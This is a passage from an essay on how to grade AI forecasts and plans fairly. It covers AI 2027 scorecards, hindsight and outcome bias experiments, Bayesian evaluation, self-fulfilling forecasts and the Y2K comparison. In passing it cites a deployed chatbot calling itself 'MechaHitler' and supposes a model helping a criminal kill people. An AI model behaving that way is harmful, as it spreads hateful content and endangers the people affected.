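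Vague wording leaves more to the grader's judgment. *AI 2027* describes companies updating their models "frequently" in late 2025. The AI Futures Project counted this as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often. A reader replied that he had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, and that he would give the prediction a B or B minus. The project's writers had also predicted that no AI in real use would still behave as badly as some did in 2023 and 2024, but a chatbot later called itself MechaHitler. The project left that prediction undecided because a footnote had limited it to behaviour that users did not provoke, and this case was partly provoked.

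Easy claims are a bigger problem because they look like successes. The project admits that one passage it graded as true, about companies writing down rules for their models and training on them, was already true when the scenario came out. A forecaster who gets five of ten real predictions right scores 50 percent, but adding ten statements that everyone already accepts raises the score to 75 percent.

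Even fairly hard predictions may not separate one view of AI from another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and others to analyse a survey in which 421 people forecast events in 2025. The median forecasts for most benchmarks were close to the actual results. People who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. So a good score for 2025 is little evidence for the dramatic events that *AI 2027* places in 2027. The AI Futures Project guessed in February that even the end of 2026 would be too early to be highly confident either way.

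### Who grades, and which plans get a grade

Most of these graders marked their own work. They know what they meant by vague claims, but they also have a reputation to protect, which can bias their verdicts. The State of AI Report tells readers to be suspicious of its partial hits and publishes a reason for every verdict so that anyone can dispute it. The AI Futures Project made some choices that lowered its score, but it judged itself mostly right on the qualitative claims. Its quantitative grades probably deserve more trust than its qualitative ones.

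AI models now do some of the scoring work. The Hamburg tracker runs AI agents every week to collect evidence and draft changes, and its owner approves each label change. In March, a reader of the February post asked ChatGPT for an updated grade, and it gave 70 percent, with a range of 60 to 80. That grade was hardly independent, since the model started from the project's 65 percent and adjusted it. But AI graders are cheap enough to apply the same rules to hundreds of old plans that no person would bother to reread.

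That would help with the problem of forgotten plans. Most year-ahead commentary on AI is never graded, as the State of AI Report's editors note, and people tend to go back to the documents that were famous or turned out well. Suppose 200 people write scenarios, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking impressive five years later through luck alone. If readers remember only the ten or so that do, foresight will seem common. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario may be remembered because of such luck. This concern applies much less to *AI 2027*, because people were already watching him when he and his colleagues wrote it.

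Another remedy is to compare everyone who answered the same question. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Most had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although it too underestimated revenue. Todd's own forecasts, also included in the comparison, were mostly too slow.

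### Technical and political forecasts

The superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics and did badly on AI. In December 2026, Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* raised the opposite worry about people who earned theirs by forecasting AI. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market.) Nardo checks Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario claim by claim and finds that the technical forecasts held up, such as chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves. Most of the political and cultural forecasts did not, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. According to Nardo, *AI 2027* fits the pattern because it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

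A plausible reason for the difference is that many measures of AI progress grow at a fairly steady rate for years, so a forecaster who extends the trend and doesn't dismiss the result as absurd will do well. There is no such trend for predicting whether a president will sign a treaty. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI goes, so the skill these forecasters are known for will become less useful.

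The evidence for this argument is thin. Nardo's list of successes leaves out a political one, the chip export controls that Kokotajlo foresaw. In the Hamburg tracker, predictions about safety, security and governance are arriving earlier than those about raw capability. In the State of AI Report's record up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, policy forecasts score 67 percent and research forecasts 63 percent. Geopolitics forecasts score only 38 percent, but there are just four of them. Research and hardware together score 56 percent, and policy and geopolitics together score 55 percent.

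The failures cluster around what the Chinese government would do and how much the public would care. The August update says that China's big push hasn't happened and that the project's largest error was about public attention to AI. The median forecaster in the survey expected 2 percent of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did. The project is unsure whether it chose the right measure, since AI seems to get more attention than a year ago. Political forecasts may therefore be harder to grade as well as to make.

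For *AI 2040*, even a good record of forecasting how fast AI improves is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept inspectors or how long a deal would last. Future scorecards will not provide better evidence, because since August the project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments step in, those forecasts will be void. To build a record relevant to the plan, the group would have to publish small political forecasts with dates, such as whether the two countries will have inspected a single data centre by the end of 2028.

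## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who fill in a scorecard usually know how things turned out, and that knowledge can distort their verdicts even when the grading rules are fair. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known result was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur separately. Suppose the river floods in the third year. A resident shows only hindsight bias if she would have accepted the engineers' 40 percent estimate beforehand but now insists that anyone could have seen the flood coming, and has no opinion about the barrier. Suppose instead that ten years pass without a flood. Her neighbour shows only outcome bias if he agrees that the chance of a flood was 40 percent and doesn't dispute the costs, but calls the council foolish because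 the barrier never held back any water.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes two ways a result can affect how someone judges a decision. The result can change what the judge thinks was probable, which then changes the judgment, or it can change the judgment directly. In real life both can happen at once, and the judgment may then be further off than either effect alone would make it.

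Moral luck, a term that the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in the 1970s, differs from both biases. It refers to praise or blame for things a person did not control. Suppose two drivers look down at their phones for the same two seconds, and a child runs in front of one of the cars and is killed. Most people blame that driver far more than the other. They need not have misjudged the risk or think that one driver's choice was worse. They may believe that someone who has killed a child has more to answer for, and whether they are right is a question for ethics.

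Baron and Hershey deliberately kept blame out of their experiments. In a 1966 study by Walster, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was greater. Baron and Hershey did not count this as outcome bias, because "responsible" can mean "deserving of punishment", and there are practical reasons to punish worse results more. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the damage is a useful clue to how careless they were.

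Suppose two AI companies release models after the same skimpy tests, and only one of the models helps a criminal kill people. It may be reasonable to sue only that company, but it would be wrong to conclude that the other tested its model more carefully.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on hindsight bias grew quickly after the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments in 1975. In these experiments, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), he gave students in Israel a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. The events were the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two patients in therapy. Each description came with four possible endings.

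Fischhoff split the students into five groups at random. One group read only the description. Each of the other four also read a final sentence presenting a different ending as what really happened, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the description. These are the averages from one of the two runs with the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

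| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Whichever ending the students read, they thought it had been more likely than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four events, and the informed students' estimate was higher in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning that something had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the effect was stronger for endings that had seemed unlikely.

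The ending that students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the description said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had read of a British victory gave that sentence 5.78, those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11, and those who had read no ending gave it 4.28. An evaluator who rereads an old AI plan can make the same mistake. The paragraph that matches later events stands out, and the evaluator can easily assume that it stood out at the time.

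Raising an estimate after learning the result isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone with no idea of the mix of red and blue balls in an urn draws five, putting each one back. The first four are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue. After the fifth draw, she should raise her estimate for blue from 50 to 57 percent. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won might likewise have learned something about mountain warfare.

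Fischhoff designed his other two experiments to deal with this. He gave 80 new students the same descriptions with an ending attached, and told them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who did not know. In the last experiment, 94 students guessed what students elsewhere, who had not been told the ending, had answered. The guesses were 8.7 points higher if the guessers had read an ending themselves. A critic who says that a planner should have seen something coming faces the same task, and students who were trying to do it properly mostly failed.

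### Remembering one's own forecasts

People also misremember what they themselves predicted. In 1972, shortly before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their original estimates.

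Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, report that about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Only 57 percent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened. The inflation was more common after a longer delay, affecting 67 percent of students after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months.

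The students therefore remembered few surprises. Yet as far as they knew, about 10 percent of the events they had given no chance took place, as did 16 percent of those they had given a 5 percent chance. Someone who forgets such misses has little reason to forecast differently next time. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, in a text that applies this research to intelligence analysts, remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

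Making a forecast did not protect the students from hindsight bias either. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never made a forecast to estimate what they would have said before the trips, and these students' answers were biased to about the same degree. So the benefit of writing a forecast down comes from rereading it later. An AI researcher who published a probability in 2023 and quotes it from memory in 2026 is in much the same position as a colleague who never published one.

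In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) separate three beliefs that people can hold after an event: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". A written record can refute the first and partly test the third. The second is about the world rather than the speaker, so a record of what someone thought can't settle it. People seem to hold this second belief more strongly the better their causal story is. They can explain almost any result in AI afterwards by citing obvious causes such as money, computing power and rivalry with China.

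Motives also affect hindsight bias, though some studies found less of it after bad results than after good ones, and others found more. One explanation that Roese and Vohs consider is how much control people had over the outcome. After their own failure, people protect themselves by saying they never could have seen it coming. After a failure they only watched, such as an election defeat, they boost their self-esteem by saying they knew it all along. If that is right, then after an AI plan fails, its authors will tend to understate how foreseeable the failure was and its critics will tend to overstate it, even if both are sincere. Looking up what each side wrote beforehand would be better than averaging their accounts.

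### How large the effect is, and what reduces it

The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If estimates follow a bell curve, the median person who knows the result gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, an effect of about the same size. Guilbault and colleagues also found a larger bias for almanac-style questions than for real events or case histories. AI plans belong with the real events, so the average may slightly overstate the bias in judging them.

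Replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the result with 431 Brazilians. They found no reliable difference, and the effect pooled across all their comparisons was 0.12. The third replication also failed, but its summary is worded almost identically to theirs and may describe the same data. Given the meta-analyses, the bias is very likely real, but Fischhoff's 10.8 points is not a constant that can be subtracted from a particular critic's estimate.

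The remedy with the best reputation is to argue for the opposite result. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned a case's correct diagnosis and then judged how likely it had seemed. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Similarly, before deciding how foolish Aschenbrenner was to expect in June 2024 that open-source models would fade, a grader could write down how that might have happened. Training costs might have outgrown what any company would spend on a model it gave away, or governments might have banned publishing weights.

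Two or three reasons why the other result could have happened are enough. People who have to come up with ten find it hard, and they tend to take the difficulty as a sign that the other result was never plausible. Roese and Vohs report that the exercise can therefore strengthen the bias. It can also backfire if the alternative depends on a single satisfying cause. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" makes the defeat look like the natural result of too little training. Similarly, the claim that open models would have faded if Washington had stopped China from getting chips makes their success look inevitable.

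Roese and Vohs say that arguing for the opposite outcome consistently reduces hindsight bias. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their average probably covers many kinds of attempt, some of them weak, so both findings can be true, but their result is a reason not to expect much from willpower. Expertise is not a reliable defence either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked it to less bias, but the 2004 one, which had more studies and a tighter definition of an expert, found no connection.

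Keeping people ignorant of results would not be a good way to prevent hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a study in which people who learned the true values remembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they were, but also made better guesses about new cases. The bias seems to be partly a by-product of learning. For example, a town should want its engineers to learn from floods even if this distorts their memory of what they used to think, provided that somebody keeps the old reports.

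The most dependable way to avoid these biases is to judge the plan without knowing the result. An evaluator could give the original documents to people who do not know what happened and ask them how likely each possible result looks. Such people would be fairly easy to find for an obscure forecast about chip exports or a minor voluntary agreement, but almost impossible to find for a famous event such as the release of ChatGPT.

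### Doctors, patients and gamblers

Baron and Hershey tested outcome bias by telling people the odds, which is meant to keep the outcome from changing their estimates of the probabilities. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

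On these figures the decision is sound. Even if only survivors gain the five extra years, a patient can expect 13.8 more years of life with the operation (92 percent of 15) and 10 without it. Twenty students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind this decision and others like it, on a scale from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable. The physician's average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

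The same students rated both versions, some distance apart, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, ratings across all the cases averaged 0.70 higher when the result was good. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight were sure they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the successes higher.

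| Study | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 0.70 higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, on a scale from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 higher |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles, on the same scale | 9.9 higher |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions and their competence | 2.9 higher for decisions, 3.4 on a 100-point scale for competence |
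| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | 18 grew more willing and 1 less willing |

Readers may suspect that the physician in the medical cases knew more about the patient than the 8 percent. The gambles in the third study avoid this doubt, because nobody knows more about a fair roulette wheel than its odds. In one gamble, a man can take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The students rated him 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost.

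The students' ratings also depended on what would have happened under the other choice. They gave a man who took the safe $200 a rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People may likewise rate an AI plan more highly because its rival failed, regardless of how strong the case for each plan was at the time of the choice.

In the fifth study, students in a course on decision making imagined that a classmate would pick a deck of cards, and that they would both win $20 if the top card was red. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards, and the other had an unknown number. The classmate drew from one deck and then from the other. If he began with the unknown deck, he was right to switch after losing but should have stayed after winning, because a red card is some evidence of more red cards. The classmate who lost had reasoned better, yet 12 of the 29 students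 who read about him became less willing to let him choose for them, and only 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the classmate who won, 13 became more willing and 1 less.

The students themselves provided some explanations. A few thought good luck was a lasting trait of physicians whose patients survive, almost like clairvoyance. Others followed the rule that a bad result is a sign of a bad decision, which is sensible in general but useless when the judge already knows everything the physician knew. Baron and Hershey suspected that a result also draws attention to the arguments consistent with it. A death during surgery, for example, draws attention to the risk of operating. They found some support for this, but not enough to explain the whole effect.

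Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first study in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found stronger results. They registered their methods and predictions in advance and recruited 692 people online. Each person read only one version of the heart case, which is closer to real life, where we see only one outcome. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. These are large effects, although they come from a single medical story.

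Only 44 participants leaned towards the view that results should not count, and they still showed the bias, with an effect of 0.64. The rest apparently did not accept the standard they were breaking. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the importance of considering the result above 4 on average. Some may have been thinking about blame despite the question, in which case part of the measured effect is moral luck. These ratings also mean that an evaluator of AI plans has to argue for judging a choice by what people could know at the time, rather than assume that readers agree.

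Professionals with a lot at stake appear to be no better. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was close. A one-point loss is almost the same evidence about a strategy as a one-point win, because the team has played about as well in both cases. Aiyer and colleagues also mention work suggesting that outcome bias shrinks if people have to consider what the decision-maker intended before they rate the decision.

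### What one result can show

Results look irrelevant in the experiments because the researchers told people everything that mattered. Outside the laboratory, judges rarely know that much, so a result is evidence. The strength of that evidence is how many times more likely the result was if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim before the result by this ratio to get the odds after it.

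Suppose that a good plan for some part of the AI transition succeeds 30 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent, because so much depends on other people. An evaluator reads a plan and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. If the plan fails, the chance that it was good falls to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.80), or about 47 percent, because good plans fail 70 percent of the time and bad ones 80 percent. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60 percent.

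So one failure should lower the evaluator's opinion by about three points, and one success should raise it by ten. Success should count for more because it is rarer here and one and a half times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, while failure is nearly as common for both. Institutions tend to react more strongly to failures. As Baron and Hershey remark, nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

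At these odds, repeated attempts provide evidence slowly. Nine failures in a row would lower the evaluator's confidence to about 23 percent. Three successes in ten attempts would leave it at 57 percent, and two successes in ten at 44 percent. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, but plans for superintelligence mostly share the same world, the same companies and the same two rival governments.

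A failure should count much more heavily against a plan if a good plan would almost certainly have worked. If good plans succeeded 90 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, one failure would cut the chance that the plan was good from 50 to 11 percent. Good plans almost always work for evacuating a building after a fire alarm, and perhaps for the simplest parts of AI security, such as keeping passwords off public websites, but not for negotiating a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

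How a plan failed can also be better evidence of its quality than the fact that it failed. Suppose a critic wrote in 2023 that companies would abandon voluntary commitments as soon as a competitor pulled ahead. Suppose also that a badly designed commitment would fail this way 40 percent of the time and a well-designed one 5 percent. If a commitment then fails this way, someone who had thought it equally likely to be well or badly designed should lower the probability that it was well designed from 50 to 11 percent. The critic must have described the failure before it happened, because afterwards anyone can find a detail that fits.

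Outcomes are most useful for judging a decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide them. Suppose an AI company releases a model and says its private tests went well, but an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the tests gave serious warnings and the company ignored them. Suppose also that serious incidents follow 40 percent of releases after ignored warnings and 5 percent of releases after clean tests. If a serious incident happens, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company ignored warnings rises to 67 percent (0.08 out of 0.12). Someone who had read the test reports would learn nothing about the company's choice from the incident. Companies that choose well therefore have a motive to publish their tests, since the evidence protects them from blame for bad luck.

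For the same reason, an evaluator who has studied a plan closely should change her judgment less when she learns the outcome. Suppose good plans succeed 30 percent of the time and bad plans 20 percent. If she was already 90 percent sure that the plan was good, its failure would lower her confidence to 89 percent.

Hindsight bias can distort the percentages used in this calculation. After a failure, an evaluator may feel that a bad plan never had more than a 5 percent chance of success and that a good one would have had an even chance. With those numbers, the failure lowers her confidence that the plan was good from 50 to 34 percent, instead of to 47. Her judgment is unfair even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly. She should set the percentages before she looks at the result, or use ones that other people wrote down earlier.

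### The speed-up of November 2026

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated a 1.7-fold uplift. Its own forecasts from August had all put the chance of that uplift below 4 percent, so they offer little support for the feeling many readers may now have that it had been coming for months.

Both biases could make a reasonable choice look like a blunder. In August, a hypothetical funder can either hold an ordinary round of grants for safety research or pay an extra $1 million to rush it. Rushing would be worth $20 million if uplift reaches 1.7 by November and nothing otherwise. At a 4 percent chance, the expected benefit is $800,000, so she is right not to rush, though only just.

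In November, a reviewer looks back at the funder's decision. If learning the outcome has doubled her estimate of the odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, she will think that the chance of a speed-up was almost 8 percent, that the expected benefit was $1.5 million, and that the funder should have paid. Looking up the August forecast would correct her. A second reviewer looks it up and agrees that waiting was the better bet at 4 percent, but still marks the funder down because the speed-up came. He already accepts the forecast, so he needs a reminder that good bets can lose.

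The old forecast shows what the project believed, which may differ from what it could have known. METR's evidence came from inside Anthropic, so an outside funder could hardly have done better in August than to use the published forecasts, while a manager at the company who relied on them would have less of an excuse. Even outsiders had a reason to adjust low forecasts upwards, because most forecasters had been underestimating AI progress for some time. But the project was known to have overestimated uplift for early 2025, so it isn't clear which way a careful forecaster should have adjusted the uplift forecast.

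The November figure still counts as evidence about the project's method. Suppose a rival method had given the speed-up a 20 percent chance, and a reader thought the two methods equally credible in August. If uplift has really reached 1.7, the chance that the project's method is the better one drops from 50 to 17 percent. But METR's range was wide, so the estimate might have come out near 1.7 even if the true figure was well below that. If there was a 10 percent chance of such a false reading, the project's method still has a 33 percent chance of being the better one.

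Hindsight could also affect opinions of the plan in *AI 2040*. Lifland's odds for the plan assume that it starts in early 2029. That will look far too late if AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the project now expects. A critic who calls the writers careless for that is using information the writers lacked in July.

She could make a better complaint from the July text alone. The writers gave 2030 as their date for superintelligence, so such a start left a margin of a year or two, and they knew their dates were uncertain. They might answer that a new American president takes office in January 2029 and nobody could count on an earlier start.

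## Plans and warnings that change the events they are judged by

Unlike a forecast about a roulette wheel, a forecast about AI can change the outcome, because people who read it may act differently. Someone who ignores this when judging a forecast can praise a false alarm that frightened people into causing the harm it predicted, or mock a good warning that prevented the harm.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and all try to withdraw their money at once. No bank can repay everyone on the same day, so it collapses. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He complained that the prophet will then cite the collapse as proof that he was right from the start.

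Many people now use "self-fulfilling" more broadly, for any forecast that becomes more likely to come true because people act on it, whether or not it was false to begin with. A self-defeating forecast becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. If engineers forecast $50 million of flood damage and the council builds a barrier in response, most of the damage may never happen.

A plan can also fail because publishing it provokes other people to work against it. Suppose the farmers across the river hear about the barrier, expect it to push water onto their fields, and raise their own bank by a metre. The next flood then pours over the town's barrier. This differs from a self-defeating forecast because the farmers' aims conflict with the council's, whereas people who act on a flood warning want the same thing as the engineers who issued it. The engineers deserve some credit if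 their warning leads to dry streets, and the council deserves some blame for the flood if it could have expected the farmers to react.

Whether a forecast helps make itself come true or false depends partly on how people respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers are hermits because a forecast of heavy traffic on the main road sends them down side roads and leaves the main road clear. Companies and governments in an AI race behave mostly like trackers, because each speeds up if it expects the others to. Merton described the same pattern in two nations that believe war is inevitable and respond to each other's "defensive" moves until their stockpiles help cause the war.

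### Forecasts that stay accurate after publication

Suppose that publishing a probability *p* for a disaster makes its real probability *f(p)*. The forecast is accurate only if *p = f(p)*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. For example, if *f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p*, the risk is 60 percent when the forecaster says there is no danger, and every ten points she adds to her forecast prompt precautions that cut the risk by five points.

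A forecaster works out privately that the risk of an event is 60 percent. She publishes that figure, which brings the risk down to 30 percent. If she corrects her forecast to 30 percent, people relax and the risk rises to 45 percent. In this example, each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the risk by half a point, so the forecast *p* that is still accurate after publication satisfies *p = 0.6 − 0.5p*, which gives *p = 0.4*, or 40 percent.

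| Published forecast | Real risk | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Suppose the risk of disaster is *f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p* when a forecaster announces a probability of *p*. Announcing certain disaster cuts the risk to 10 percent, while the accurate forecast of 40 percent leaves it at 40. In this case, the forecast that lowers the risk most also gets the worst score for accuracy. The forecaster probably can't announce certain disaster twice with the same effect, because people will stop believing her. If they respond only half as strongly, the formula becomes *f(p) = 0.6 − 0.25p*, and the accurate forecast rises to 48 percent. So a forecaster needs to know how far people will believe her, and Palacio-Vera doubts that real forecasters can know enough to find the accurate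 figure even when it exists.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that influential economic forecasts always invalidate themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that an accurate public forecast does exist if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why with a drawing of a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A line across the square shows the outcome that each forecast would produce. If the line is unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

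If *f* does jump, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a government acts only when the published risk reaches 50 percent, and the real risk is 70 percent if it does nothing and 20 percent if it acts. Any forecast below 50 percent will then be too low, and any forecast of 50 percent or more will be too high. Economists disagree about how common such cases are. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed that an accurate public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) argued that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

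The forecaster can get around the jump if she may choose her forecast at random. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that such forecasts can always match outcomes on average. In the example, she could publish 49.9 percent six times in ten and 50 percent the other four. The disaster would then happen half the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5), as forecast. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. The forecasts in the example would be useless because they stay near 50 percent while the real risk jumps between 20 and 70 percent.

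More than one self-fulfilling forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published chance of a collapse is below 30 percent and panic otherwise. The real chance is 2 percent if they stay calm and 95 percent if they panic, so forecasts of 2 and 95 percent are both accurate. A grader who looked only at accuracy would give high marks to a forecaster who published 95 percent, even if the resulting panic destroyed the bank.

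Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended these ideas to machine-learning models, which make many predictions at once. They replaced *f(p)* with a map from each model to the data that would result from using it. For example, a bank's model may rate a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. They call a model stable if it fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. They call a model optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce.

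In the disaster example, 40 percent is the stable forecast, but 42.5 percent gets the best expected Brier score. The slight exaggeration makes the disaster rarer and therefore easier to predict, which improves the expected score from 0.240 to 0.239. That gain is trivial, but it means that even a grader who rewards accuracy gives forecasters a small reason to exaggerate the risk.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when a forecaster can reach a stable answer by repeatedly updating on the latest results. This works if people respond weakly enough to the forecast. In the first example, the revisions go 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41 and approach 40. If people respond three times as strongly, so that *f(p) = 1 − 1.5p* (but never below zero), 40 percent is still the accurate forecast. But a forecaster who starts at 50 will go to 25, 62.5, 6 and 91, and then alternate between 0 and 100 forever. Outsiders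 would think she was incompetent, although each time she published the risk she had last observed.

A simpler remedy is to publish two forecasts. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving one probability that assumes no response and another that allows for countermeasures, such as "60 percent if nobody does anything, 40 percent if people react as I expect". The public learns what it would risk by ignoring the warning, and the forecaster doesn't have to exaggerate. But if people do react, the first forecast can't be scored, because its condition wasn't met, so graders need another way to check whether the danger was real.

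### The Year 2000 problem

A warning that worked and a warning that was false can both end with nothing happening. One way to tell them apart is to look at places that ignored the warning. The Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem is a good test because every country had the same deadline but some prepared much more than others.

Many computer systems stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that power, water and banking would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The world spent as much as $500 billion checking, rewriting and replacing systems, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), and almost nothing went wrong when the date changed.

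The United States and Australia had prepared thoroughly for Y2K, and Australia alone spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. Italy started its programme only in early 1999, and *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* in The Christian Science Monitor reported that a cabinet undersecretary had apologised for the delay. The head of Italy's Y2K body estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Russia's defence ministry skipped line-by-line checks of its software for lack of time, according to Nextgov (1999). A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. But nothing serious happened in Italy, or in the many small businesses and schools elsewhere that had done little to prepare.

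Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted and that "fix on failure", meaning repairing systems when they broke, would have been better for nearly all systems. He answers two objections. The first is that Italy had fewer computers to go wrong. He thinks this may be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy. He also argues that countries still running old software should have had more trouble, because old software was the most likely to use two-digit years. The second is that Italy borrowed solutions that Americans had paid for. Quiggin replies that borrowing would not have helped much if engineers really had to check huge numbers of devices one by one, and that if it did help, Australia could have borrowed too.

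This reply is a good argument against Australia's policy, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. Somebody has to write the repairs, so countries can't all rely on work done elsewhere. Places that ignored a warning are a fair comparison only if other people's precautions didn't protect them, and Italians presumably bought much of the same corrected software as Australians. Italy had also worked on its most critical systems. The comparison therefore shows that Australia's large extra effort achieved very little beyond what Italy's modest one did, but it leaves open what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

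Tests from before the deadline help with that question. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects many of them, though Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work and so has a reputation to defend. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system shut down and would let nobody in or out. In December 1999 a real failure in credit-card machines delayed thousands of British shoppers. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4 percent of those, or roughly three, had a problem.

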